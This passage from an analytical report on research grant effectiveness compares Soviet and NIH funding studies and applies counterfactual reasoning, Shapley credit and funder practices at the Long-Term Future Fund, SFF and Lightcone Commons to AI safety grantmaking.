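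Ganguli illustrates her comparison with two physicists who each published two papers in 1992. One qualified because of an earlier paper from 1988, while the other did not because her earlier paper came out in 1987. Neither could have timed that earlier paper to meet the rule, which the foundation announced years later. Ganguli did not use the cutoff at the other end of the window, in 1993, because scientists might have hurried papers into print once they knew the rule.

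Scientists just above the line were only 15 percentage points more likely to have a grant than those just below it, partly because many who qualified never applied. Crossing the line added about 0.4 papers per scientist from 1994 to 1997, or roughly 2.6 for each additional grant. Her regression estimate for the same years is lower, at 1.9. She estimates that a grant added 4.8 papers from 1994 to 2002, compared with the 3.5 that a scientist just below the line published. A grant also raised the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. She counted anyone who published nothing in those years as having left science, though some may have kept working.

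Dividing by a small jump in funding magnifies errors. Ganguli had to match grantees to authors by name, and if she missed some near the line, the true jump could have been 20 percentage points. The increase of 0.4 papers per scientist would then mean two papers per grant. She also made a comparison that needs no division, following scientists just either side of the line before and after 1993, whether or not they took the money. She found that those who qualified published 20% more a year. The two estimates agree, because 4.8 more papers on a base of 3.5, for an extra 15% of scientists, would produce a rise of 21%. However, they use overlapping data. She found no jump at an imaginary line of four papers, where scientists on both sides qualified.

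| | Jacob and Lefgren | Ganguli |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | about $1.7 million | $500 |
| Period in which they counted papers | 5 years | 9 years |
| Papers without the grant | about 14 | 3.5 |
| Papers added | 1 | 4.8 |
| Increase | 7% | about 140% |
| Grant money per added paper | $1.7 million | about $100 |

The last row exaggerates the contrast because $500 went much further in Russia in 1993. Measured in salaries, an added Soviet paper cost about a fifth of a year's pay. The American professors whom Myers and Tham surveyed earned an average of about $157,000, so an added NIH paper cost nearly 11 years of their pay. Salary is a rough measure because NIH grants also pay for staff and equipment, but those expenses can't explain all of a gap of about fifty to one.

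The gains in publications peaked in 1999–2000, long after anyone could have been living on the original $500, and it is harder to say why the grant still mattered then. The money may have supported people through the worst year, until conditions improved. Ganguli also mentions the grant's prestige and the hope of more money.

### Did the rejected Americans find other money?

Jacob and Lefgren's explanation fits their result, but so does the possibility that a professor with a salary and a laboratory would publish almost as many papers without the grant, even if nobody replaced the money.

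There is fairly direct evidence that junior scientists who narrowly miss a grant replace most of the money. Kellogg Insight's *Early Career Failures Can Make You Stronger in the Long Run* reports on research that started from all 778,219 R01 applications between 1990 and 2005 and identified 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won and 623 who had narrowly missed. A grant averaged $1.3 million over five years, but during those years the near-miss scientists received only $0.29 million less from the NIH than the winners did. The researchers found no sign that other funders had made up the difference. The near-miss scientists seem to have replaced most of the money by winning later NIH grants.

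Applicants who narrowly miss a grant don't always catch up with those who narrowly win one. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) found that narrow winners in a large Dutch programme collected more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as losers with nearly identical scores. According to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, 60% of winners entered a later contest, against 40% of those who had just missed. If each person who applied later had raised the same amount, this difference would have made the winners' total one and a half times the losers'. The rest of the gap would have to come from winning more often or winning larger sums, and Bol and colleagues found that later reviewers judged previous winners more favourably.

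More money does not always bring more papers either. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compares successful and unsuccessful British applicants. The winners had far higher research income afterwards, but the two groups did not differ significantly in publications or citations. This is weaker evidence than a near-miss comparison because it makes the groups alike only in recorded characteristics. Still, it suggests that replacement funding can't fully explain small effects. Some researchers with secure posts may gain little from extra money.

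Ganguli's data allow a comparison between Moscow and elsewhere within one programme. Outside Moscow, scientists who qualified published 37% more a year than those who just missed. In Moscow, the grant raised publications at first, but she found no significant effect in the longer run or on whether people stayed in science. Moscow had more alternative funding, which is consistent with the replacement explanation, but it also had better jobs outside research and higher prices, so $500 bought less there.

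The Soviet and American cases therefore differ in at least two ways that matter to a funder. The Americans could often get other grants, and many could probably have kept working for a while without one, but most of the Soviet scientists had neither option.

### What rejection does

Being turned down may itself change what applicants write, so narrow losers may not show what would have happened if the grant had never existed. Suppose a researcher would write four papers if there were no programme, six if she won a grant and three if she lost, because the refusal discouraged her. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers would give an effect of three papers. Two of those are papers the grant adds to a winner's output, and the third is a paper the loser would have written if there had been no programme.

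Discouragement of this kind can be severe. In the NIH research on junior scientists, narrowly missing a grant led to about a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over ten years. But those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. One possible explanation is that the less determined people had left. The researchers tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the remaining near-miss applicants still did better. They concluded that failure may have taught people something or made them try harder.

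None of this shows that refusing grants is good for a field. As a rough illustration, suppose 80 of 100 winners and 67 of 100 losers stay, and each of them publishes 20 papers. The winners produce 1,600 papers, about 213 of them highly cited, and the losers produce 1,340, about 216 of them highly cited. Refusing the grants would then leave the field with 260 fewer papers but about the same number of highly cited ones. It would also leave 13 fewer people who could train others, and some of those who left may have needed only one more attempt.

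The University of Amsterdam (2018) reports Thijs Bol's suggestion that funders contact near-winners and encourage them to apply again. Sending an email takes almost no effort, and the NIH evidence suggests that many near-winners could benefit from the encouragement.

Applying may also change what people write. A researcher who has to explain her plan in ten pages may discover that it doesn't work, or may end up with half a paper. Near-miss comparisons can't detect this effect because both groups applied. Comparing applicants with people who never applied would bring back the selection problem, since ambitious researchers are more likely to apply. In Ganguli's case, the application can hardly have mattered because it required little more than three publications and a signature. Applying could matter a good deal for independent researchers, who have no colleagues nearby to make them write a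 plan.

### Which case does an unsalaried safety researcher resemble?

The most important similarity between a full-time independent researcher and the Soviet scientists is that the grant pays for food and rent. If the researcher runs out of money, she will probably take another job and may stop doing research altogether, whereas an NIH applicant who misses a grant usually still has an employer.

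Her opportunities outside research are very different, though. If she can earn a good salary as a software engineer, her situation is more like that of a scientist in Moscow, where the grant did not detectably keep people in science. A researcher in a country with low wages and no local safety institute is more like the scientists outside Moscow, and the same grant lasts longer there. The average Long-Term Future Fund grant of about $37,000 would cover only five months for the independent researcher who expected to earn $90,000 a year, whereas the Soviet grant covered a year.

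The Soviet scientists were also more experienced than many people who apply to safety funders. Those near the cutoff had first published about 17 years earlier, so the money kept trained people working, whereas a newcomer may spend most of a first grant finding out what is worth working on. Soviet science had also declined so much that half of the scientists just below the cutoff published nothing between 1998 and 2002. The 140% increase was from that low base, so it is not a sensible forecast for someone who already posts every month.

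The American result is the better guide when another funder would have paid. Several funders support AI safety, and an applicant one of them is keen to fund will often appeal to the others. The American result is also the better guide for someone who has a salaried job in AI safety and wants money for a side project. A part-time researcher with a job outside AI safety fits neither case well. She can support herself without the grant, like the American applicants, but has no paid time for research, so the effect depends mainly on whether the money lets her work fewer hours at her job.

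The evidence favours an effect well above 7% for an applicant with no other backer and no salary, but how far above is a guess.

### What it would take to find out

No AI safety funder appears to have published a near-miss comparison. To make one, a funder would need to score every application before deciding, set a cutoff and mostly keep to it. If its staff discuss each case until they agree, there may be no cutoff around which to compare applicants. The funder would then have to count forum posts, papers and code in the same way for rejected and funded applicants. It would also need to know what other grants or jobs the rejected applicants found. Otherwise, it could not tell whether a grant made no difference because it was useless or because applicants could find other support. Rejected applicants may not answer a survey, so public records would be a safer way to count output, though they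 would miss private work.

The harder problem is finding enough applicants. Suppose unfunded applicants near the line write four posts a year on average, with a standard deviation of four, so that many write one or two and a few write a dozen. For an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two random groups needs about

people on each side = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

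A near-miss comparison needs more applicants because those with higher scores are also more likely to get grants, and the researcher has to separate the effect of the grant from differences related to the score. Assuming three times as many applicants is reasonable for planning.

| Extra posts a year from a grant | Increase | People on each side, chosen by lot | People on each side, near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
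| 4 | 100% | 16 | 48 |
| 2 | 50% | 64 | 192 |
| 1 | 25% | 256 | 768 |

Detecting an effect as small as the 7% that Jacob and Lefgren found would take more than 3,000 people in each group, even if a lottery chose the winners. Small studies can easily miss effects that matter. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov 2014) compared applicants in two Russian medical competitions. The one for more senior scientists had 22 winners and 19 losers. With groups of that size and the spread assumed here, a study would reliably detect an increase only if it were about three and a half posts a year or more, close to a doubling.

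The Long-Term Future Fund made about 245 grants a year in the period to April 2023, including those outside AI safety. If a tenth went to people just above the funding cutoff, and as many people fell just below it, the fund could add about 25 people to each side of the comparison every year. It could detect a doubling after two years, but would need almost eight years to detect an increase of 50%. Several funders could detect these effects sooner by pooling their records, if they scored applicants in comparable ways.

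Drawing lots among applicants whom the reviewers can't tell apart would cut the wait for a 50% increase to about two and a half years. The fund would make the same number of grants and give up only its choice between people it had already judged about equal.

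## How do AI safety funders estimate what a grant will add?

AI safety funders have no near-miss results to go by, so they judge each application on what they know about the applicant and the field. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), who closed it in August 2026, left a long public record of how they did this. EA Funds, which housed the fund, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. When explaining their decisions, the managers wrote much more about whether the research was good than about whether it would have happened without the grant.

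### From the form to the vote

The LTFF required applicants to explain what impact their project would have on the world, how they would know whether it had met its goal, and what "the path to impact" was. *Grant applications and grand narratives* quotes this question and criticizes it for seeming to call for a grand story even when the project is narrow. The question is also about the project's impact rather than the grant's, and a grant for an important project adds nothing if the researcher would have done the same work without it.

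To estimate what a grant adds, a manager needs to know what the applicant will do if the fund turns her down. Her other pending applications help show this, and *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* advises applicants to tell each funder where else they have applied. Her account of her plans is less reliable because she, like the firms in Falk's survey, has a reason to exaggerate what the money would change.

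At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager, the principal investigator, assessed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), the threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and had risen to 2.9 by August 2023. An application that three managers scored 4, 3 and 1.5, for an average of 2.83, would have received a grant in June 2023 but not in August.

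These scores mainly reflect how likely the managers thought an application was to deserve funding, not how much a grant would add. The managers also scored applications less precisely when the answer was obvious. A score of 4 therefore doesn't mean a grant is twice as valuable as one with a score of 2.

Explicit calculations were uncommon. One manager guessed that he and his colleagues made them for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had made them for whole types of grant, such as support for independent researchers, but mostly used rules of thumb for individual cases. A third compared each application with a grant that was only just worth making. If that grant was $30,000 and an applicant wanted $90,000, the manager would ask whether funding the applicant was better than making three of the $30,000 grants. This comparison accounts for what would happen without the money only if the manager thinks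 to include it.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had little time for each application. Asya Bergal, the fund's former chair, writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and that EA Funds had one full-time employee. In early 2023, about 90 applications arrived each month. Eight part-time managers working those hours would together have had between one and four hours for each application, including time to write up their decisions.

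Bergal and colleagues report that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37.4% of all applications and half of those it didn't desk-reject (refuse without a full evaluation), so it must have desk-rejected about a quarter.

### Why John Wentworth got $35,000

In 2021 the fund gave John Wentworth, an independent researcher, $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that trained AI systems will tend to pick out the same features of the world that people do. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the manager Evan Hubinger explained that he found the project very exciting and that researchers he respected wanted Wentworth's work to continue. He would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't liked the project, because he thought people who had done good research should have "a sort of tenure". Four of the fund's six managers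 gave the application the highest possible score.

Hubinger did not discuss what Wentworth would have done without the $35,000. Wentworth might have lived on savings, found another funder or taken a job, and the grant would have added a different amount in each case. The managers' summary said the money would "enable him to produce more work of this kind", which assumes he would otherwise have produced less. According to EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021), they recommended his next grant, of $50,000, to a private funder later that year instead of paying for it with the LTFF's donations. If a private donor was already willing to support him in the spring, the first grant was replaceable, meaning someone else would have made it.

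Adam Gleave, another manager, considered other sources of funding when he recommended $250,000 for Amon Elders to do a PhD in computer science with a focus on AI safety. Gleave was often reluctant to fund PhDs because governments, universities and supervisors already pay for most of the students he would want to support. A fund like the LTFF therefore gets a disproportionate number of applications from people whom others have turned down, a problem called adverse selection. But Elders was not a UK citizen and was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit. The sources still open to him had earlier deadlines, so waiting for them would have delayed his PhD by a year. These obstacles explained why a good candidate lacked money. They also suggest that the grant may have let him start a year earlier rather than made his whole career possible. Gleave thought that most of the fund's PhD grants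 had probably only brought forward a student's start.

Gleave also tried to price additional hours. A PhD student at Oxford with a stipend of £15,000 a year, who wished to remain anonymous, received $41,869 to spend on things such as a cleaning service, ready-made meals and home office equipment. Gleave expected $20,000 a year to buy between 2 and 8 extra hours of productive work a week. Over a 50-week year, that is

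$20,000 ÷ (8 × 50) = $50 an hour, or $20,000 ÷ (2 × 50) = $200 an hour

He would have been very excited to buy an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50, weakly in favour at $100, and inclined against it at $200. This range was too wide to settle the question by itself, but he was at least estimating the right quantity, since hours taken from cooking and cleaning add to the total time spent on research.

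What independent researchers would do without a grant is harder to describe. Gleave recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who had recently finished a PhD in distributed computing, to spend a year on alignment. Gleave was usually cautious about long periods of independent research because it is hard to be productive alone, but Shimi had research experience and a weekly hour of mentoring from Hubinger. Shimi also wanted to work at an organisation and had struggled to find a job during the pandemic. If he had kept looking without the grant, he might have gone on writing in the meantime, as he had since 2020, but Gleave did not estimate how much.

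The size of a grant can also depend on what the researcher could do without it. Oliver Habryka, who recommended Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant, generally started from what a person could earn in industry and took off 30%. He wanted to pay enough that talented people would not all leave for companies, but not so much that the fund attracted people who mainly wanted a well-paid job without supervision.

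Grant managers can reasonably concentrate on the quality of applicants' work when it varies greatly. If a manager thinks one researcher's papers are worth ten times another's, misjudging whether another funder would pay may matter less than misjudging the papers. But managers can easily neglect what would happen if they refused a grant, because they can only infer it, whereas they can see an applicant's past papers.

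### What another dollar would have bought

Donors to a fund also have to estimate what their money will add. Someone who admired Wentworth's research and gave the LTFF $35,000 in 2021 would not have bought more of it, because the managers would have funded him without her donation. Her money would have paid for a marginal grant, which is the weakest grant a fund still makes or the next one it would make with more money.

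The Long-Term Future Fund illustrated this in 2023 with fictional grants. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Linchuan Zhang, another fund manager, then picked applications at random from each level of spending, and Zhang altered and combined them to protect the applicants' privacy.

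| Money for six months | A grant that the fund might add at this level |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study new ways that advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests ($75,000) |
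| $7.5 million | A year in a new area for a computer science PhD whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Travel to a conference to present a paper that the managers don't consider very important ($2,000) |

With $1.2 million, the fund would have paid for nearly everything in the first two rows and $200,000 worth of projects from the third. Its actual threshold in August 2023 was between the second and third rows. Zhang said a common kind of application near that threshold comes from a recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months of funding for a project that excites a well-known mentor but not the fund's managers.

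The threshold for funding a grant depended heavily on donations. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the threshold they adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants they made earlier that year. In 2023 they also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants above the new threshold, because they did not know how much money they would have.

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another fictionalised list of grants at or just below its threshold. One was $6,000 for someone with a full-time job in industry to spend weekends building readable programs that could replace parts of a language model. At $50 an hour this would pay for 120 hours, but the description covers only the project and the applicant's record, so readers can't tell whether the applicant would have worked those hours without the grant. Another was $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book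 on AI governance after other funders had paid for the earlier parts. Someone who has written half a book has good reasons to finish it, so the money may mainly have affected when the book appeared.

### When someone else would have paid

Whether a grant adds anything depends on three probabilities. Suppose that a funded researcher finishes her work with probability *p*, that another funder would pay her the same sum with probability *q* if this one refused, and that she would finish unpaid with probability *s*. Without this grant, she either gets the other funder's money or works without any:

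chance without the grant = *qp* + (1 − *q*)*s*

With the grant, the chance is *p*. Subtracting one from the other gives

rise in the chance of the work = *p* − *qp* − (1 − *q*)*s* = (1 − *q*)(*p* − *s*)

A grant raises the chance that a researcher finishes a work by (1 − *q*)(*p* − *s*), where *q* is the chance that someone else would have paid, *p* is the chance of finishing if paid, and *s* is the chance of finishing if unpaid. If *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.3, the researcher would have had a 50% chance of finishing without this grant. The grant raises that chance by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so a $40,000 grant costs about $133,000 per additional work.

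This calculation leaves out the money the other funder saves. There was a 40% chance that it would have spent $40,000 on the researcher, so it saves $16,000 on average. The value of that saving depends on how the funder uses the money.

| What the other funder does with the savings | Additional works from the savings | Total additional works | Cost of each to the first funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends them outside the field | 0 | 0.3 | $133,000 |
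| Buys additional works at $160,000 each | 0.1 | 0.4 | $100,000 |
| Buys additional works at $80,000 each | 0.2 | 0.5 | $80,000 |

The last figure is also what the grant would have cost per additional work if *q* had been zero. So if the other funder can use its money as effectively as the first, the field does equally well whichever of them pays. A replaceable grant is wasteful to the extent that the other funder has worse uses for its money than the first.

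Applicants sometimes reveal *q*. David Reber, who wanted to test a cautious design for AI agents, lowered his request to the LTFF after another source gave him money, and received only $3,273. A funder can also look for people other funders are unlikely to reach. After the LTFF began accepting applications at any time instead of in rounds, Bergal thought this let it make many grants that other funders would not have made, because their programmes had deadlines or a narrower scope.

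Otherwise *q* is a guess, and it will often be highest for the most impressive applicants. Suppose two people each want $40,000. A well-known researcher has *p* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, and a newcomer has *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.1. The grant raises the chance of the well-known researcher's work by 0.08, at $500,000 per additional work. It raises the chance of the newcomer's work by 0.36, at $111,000 per additional work. A funder that counted only its own effect would choose the newcomer unless the well-known researcher's work was worth at least four and a half times as much.

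But if every funder reasons this way, each will leave the well-known researcher to the others, and she may get nothing. Her *q* was 0.8 only because other funders were willing to pay. For funders as a group, the two grants are equally good, because payment raises each person's chance of finishing by 0.4.

Some funders also get part of their money from other funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports another $675,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which also funds AI safety work. If one of these donors would otherwise have funded an applicant directly, the LTFF's grant may have saved that donor little, because some of the money came from that donor.

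### Dividing the credit

When several funders support the same person, each can truthfully claim the whole result. Suppose a researcher needs $40,000 to leave her job and two funders each give $20,000. If either had refused, she would have stayed in the job. If the money raised her chance of finishing the work by 0.5, each funder can claim all of that increase, and their claims add up to 1.0, twice the real effect. If instead each funder would have paid the full $40,000 alone, neither one's refusal would have changed anything, so each one's effect is zero even though the money made her work possible.

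The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides credit so that the shares always add up to the total. Each participant's share is the amount a project gains when they join, averaged over every possible order in which participants could join one at a time. In both cases above, two funders would get 0.25 each. Where both are needed, the project gains 0.5 when the second funder joins, and where one is enough, it gains 0.5 when the first joins.

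The researcher should count too, since there is no work without her. Suppose either funder could pay in full and, as before, she has a 0.3 chance of finishing unpaid and a 0.8 chance if paid. Three participants can join in six orders. The first funder adds something only if the researcher has already joined and the other funder hasn't, which is true of one order in six:

each funder's share = 0.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.08

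The researcher adds 0.3 in the two orders where she joins first and 0.8 in the four where she joins after a funder, so her share is (2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.63. The three shares add up to 0.8, the chance that the work gets finished.

This is a fair way to write an annual report, but a poor guide to whether to make the grant. If the second funder is certain to pay, the first still gets a share of 0.08, even though its grant does nothing for this researcher and only affects what the second funder does with the money it saves. The shares also depend on who counts as a participant, so adding a mentor, or an employer who agreed to unpaid leave, would change them all.

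Funders have sometimes split the cost instead. The LTFF offered David Krueger $200,000 for a new AI safety laboratory at the University of Cambridge, and expected the SFF to want to support him too. The two agreed that the first $120,000 of any SFF money for Krueger would go to the LTFF. Krueger did not have to wait, and if part of the grant proved replaceable, the LTFF would get that part back to spend on someone else. When Rethink Priorities applied to the LTFF, the managers paid 25% of its requested budget, which Bergal guessed was their fair share given Rethink's other funding opportunities.

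### Curves, regrantors and ACX Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a more formal method called the S-Process. According to the fund, advisers called recommenders evaluate the applicants, discuss their disagreements, and update a simulation of where the money would go. Each adviser gives every applicant a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Suppose an adviser values one researcher's first $30,000 at 10 points per dollar and any further funding at 4, and values all funding for a second researcher at 6. If the adviser has $50,000 to allocate, the first researcher gets $30,000 and the second gets $20,000.

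These curves can account for money from other funders. If the first researcher already has $30,000 from another funder, the adviser can start that researcher's curve at 4 points, and the second researcher will then get the full $50,000. This is easier than guessing *q*, but it works only for money already promised.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in July 2026, extends the method to many funders. Each funder ranks projects, or ranks the evaluators whose judgement it wants to follow (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If a funder with $3 million and one with $1 million both want a project to receive $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. If the smaller funder wants the project to receive $150,000, it pays the last $50,000 alone.

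The platform shows funders how they and others would split the cost of each project, so they can come close to observing *q* instead of guessing it. It also lets them rank a popular project lower and leave others to pay for it. Every funder can respond to such a change, and a round ends only when all of them approve their final grants, but honesty still matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who co-organised the AI Alignment Prize and has been an evaluator for the SFF, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the SFF has been unusually good at getting people not to game its system, and that the new platform will need the same norm.

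Regranting relies on personal knowledge instead. A donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field, and that person makes grants without a committee. On Manifund, a site that runs such a programme, one regrantor supported the organisation Lightcone partly because it "can't get funded from many of the usual places", which is an argument about *q*. A regrantor who talks to a researcher every month may also know whether she has savings or a job offer, and so estimate *s* better than a manager who has three hours for her application. But the regrantor may also be her friend, which could bias the decision.

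Some early grants are designed so that later funding can replace them. On Lightcone Commons, an individual grantor can pay a project $10,000 immediately, and the first $10,000 that the next round awards the project goes back to the grantor. If the round awards that much, the early payment only got the project its money some months sooner. If the round awards nothing, the early payment was money that the other funders would not have given. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a similar scheme, and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the early money that went beyond the eventual recommendations at $0.59 million.

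Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a grant programme for many kinds of projects. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he reports funding 42 of 654 applications. He refused many good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had a conflict of interest or did not have enough money. His refusal is therefore weak evidence that a project is bad, and another funder that treated it as a warning would set *q* too low.

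Alexander has also considered who else might pay. An index of his archive quotes him as concluding that, of two projects, he should fund the one on global poverty and "ask the Long Term Future Fund to fund the AI safety one". This makes sense if the LTFF was likely to agree and no comparable funder would have paid for the poverty project. But funding the AI safety project would have left the LTFF with less money for its marginal grants. So Alexander was in effect choosing between the poverty project and the last grant the LTFF would otherwise have made, which might have been for a graduate's six months of independent study.

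### Who else would pay in 2026?

The chance that another funder will step in has probably risen, though unevenly, since the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Wentworth his $35,000. In late 2024, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* doubted that anyone would fully replace the fund soon, because proposed alternatives often failed quickly or did less than their founders had planned. But *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) reported that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical safety research and for people changing careers. The fund's managers also had other work they thought more valuable, and found it legally awkward to make some of the unusual grants they liked best.

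About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million or so will go to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so will go to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened in August 2026. Individuals can apply to the new fund at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000. Its starting money would pay for about 25 grants of $40,000. The LTFF spent an average of $760,000 a month in the period to April 2023, so the new fund will need many more donations to replace it.

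Lightcone Commons is larger. Habryka expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around 22 October 2026 and a new round every three months. It accepts applications from individuals and has imported recent ones from the LTFF and Manifund. Researchers can now reach several funders with one application instead of finding each one themselves, which should raise *q* for anyone the funders like. The increase should be smaller for researchers in Russia or India, because Habryka has found it nearly impossible to send money to either country.

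Much of the other new money is for institutions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, whose partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports £27 million in total funding and 60 projects chosen from more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Its three example projects come from a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. *Funding*, a list of AI safety funders from March 2026, includes one programme from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences with grants of up to $5 million and another that offers $300,000 to $1 million. Someone who wants $6,000 for weekend research is unlikely to get it from these programmes, though a laboratory that wins one of their grants might hire her.

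Coefficient Giving affects individual researchers partly through other funders. It used to give the LTFF money and refer some applicants to EA Funds. Dustin Moskovitz, whose giving it has long handled, is also one of the larger funders in the first Lightcone Commons round. A researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving might therefore still receive some of his money through an evaluator with different views.

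Donations from employees of AI companies could change the funding situation most. The LTFF's managers report interest in how to spend billions of dollars from these donors. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to all causes. Much of this money has yet to arrive. EA Funds expects the field to run short of organisations that can use it, and says that many large funders still don't make grants as small as $25,000.

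With *p* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.3, a $40,000 grant might look like this for three kinds of applicant. The values of *q* are illustrative guesses.

| Applicant | *q* | Rise in the chance of the work | Cost per additional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established researcher whom several funders know | 0.7 | 0.15 | $267,000 |
| Promising newcomer with a mentor | 0.4 | 0.30 | $133,000 |
| Researcher without contacts, or in a country that is hard to pay | 0.1 | 0.45 | $89,000 |

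These differences will matter more as money becomes more plentiful. When funds were short in 2023, a funder that didn't have to pay the established researcher could use the savings to fund a strong application it would otherwise have refused. If funders can already afford every strong application, they will spend the savings on a weak one or leave them unspent, so the savings will do less to offset the higher cost in the first row.

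Even when *q* is high, the other funder's money may come too late. An applicant who missed the August deadline for Lightcone Commons will not hear until about 22 January 2027, and may wait another month for the money. EA Funds warns that people who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. For someone whose savings will run out in November, *q* should be the chance that another funder pays by then. A part-time researcher with a salary can wait for the next round, so a quick grant may only let her start a few months earlier.

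## What have reviews of past AI safety grantees found?

People who have reviewed AI safety grants and training programmes have mostly counted how many recipients produced research or found work in the field. These counts help a funder estimate *p*, the chance that someone finishes a piece of work if paid. To estimate *s*, the chance of finishing unpaid, a reviewer would have to follow similar applicants the funder turned down, and nobody seems to have published such a follow-up.

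### Three claims about one grant

In *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, fund manager Linchuan Zhang noted that the fund had supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of a paper on sparse autoencoders. These tools separate a language model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Three claims about such a grant are easy to confuse: that the grantee did good work, that the grant caused the work, and that the grant caused a career. All three may be true in Cunningham's case, but each needs different evidence.

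Someone who knows the subject has to read the paper to judge whether the work was good. Zhang found the results exciting but said he was not an expert. Anthropic later published similar research that attracted a lot of attention, which suggests the topic was worth pursuing.

To show that the grant caused the paper, a reviewer would need to know what Cunningham would have done without the money. That depends on facts such as savings, job offers, other applications and how far the research had got when the grant arrived. If Anthropic would have published its later paper anyway, the grant mainly gave the field a similar result somewhat sooner.

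Zhang also wrote that he believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. If Cunningham was one of them, the fund could take credit for that career only if Anthropic would not have made the offer without the funded work. Even then, the field might not have gained a researcher. Thomas-Walters (2026) points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that placing a training programme's participant in a job adds someone to the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have filled it.

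The Long-Term Future Fund also gave $40,000 to Logan Smith, whose team published the sparse autoencoder results. The fund listed the grant's purpose as building language-model tools to help alignment researchers with feedback and content generation. A reviewer who looked only for those tools could have missed the results the fund was proudest of.

### How often the work went well

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the most systematic outside review of LTFF grants. It covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so each grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and judged the other 23 mostly by searching Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum.

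| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, at least met expectations. If all six grants in the last row also went well, the share would be 74%. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40%, which is closer to those eleven grants' share of the money, 41%. He first took a lack of online information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

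Sempere also noticed that grantees who had experience with the work they proposed had done much better. He suggested that people often work on something for free, show that they can do it, and only later get paid. If so, the grantees who look best in a review may be the ones most likely to have carried on without the money.

For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* in 2022, Scott Alexander collected one-year reports from grantees in many fields, who scored their own projects out of 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". Of the 33 scores he published, 24 were above 5 and five were below. The average, including some private projects, was 6.5. Alexander thought grantees might have been too pessimistic when they applied, might be exaggerating their progress, or might really have done better than expected. The last was plausible because a large new funder, the FTX Future Fund,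 had since given several of them much bigger grants.

On these scores, 85% of the projects at least met expectations, compared with 65% of the LTFF grants that Sempere had enough information to judge. The gap is in the direction one would expect if people overrate their own work, but the projects were too different for it to measure by how much.

### Asking whether the work would have existed

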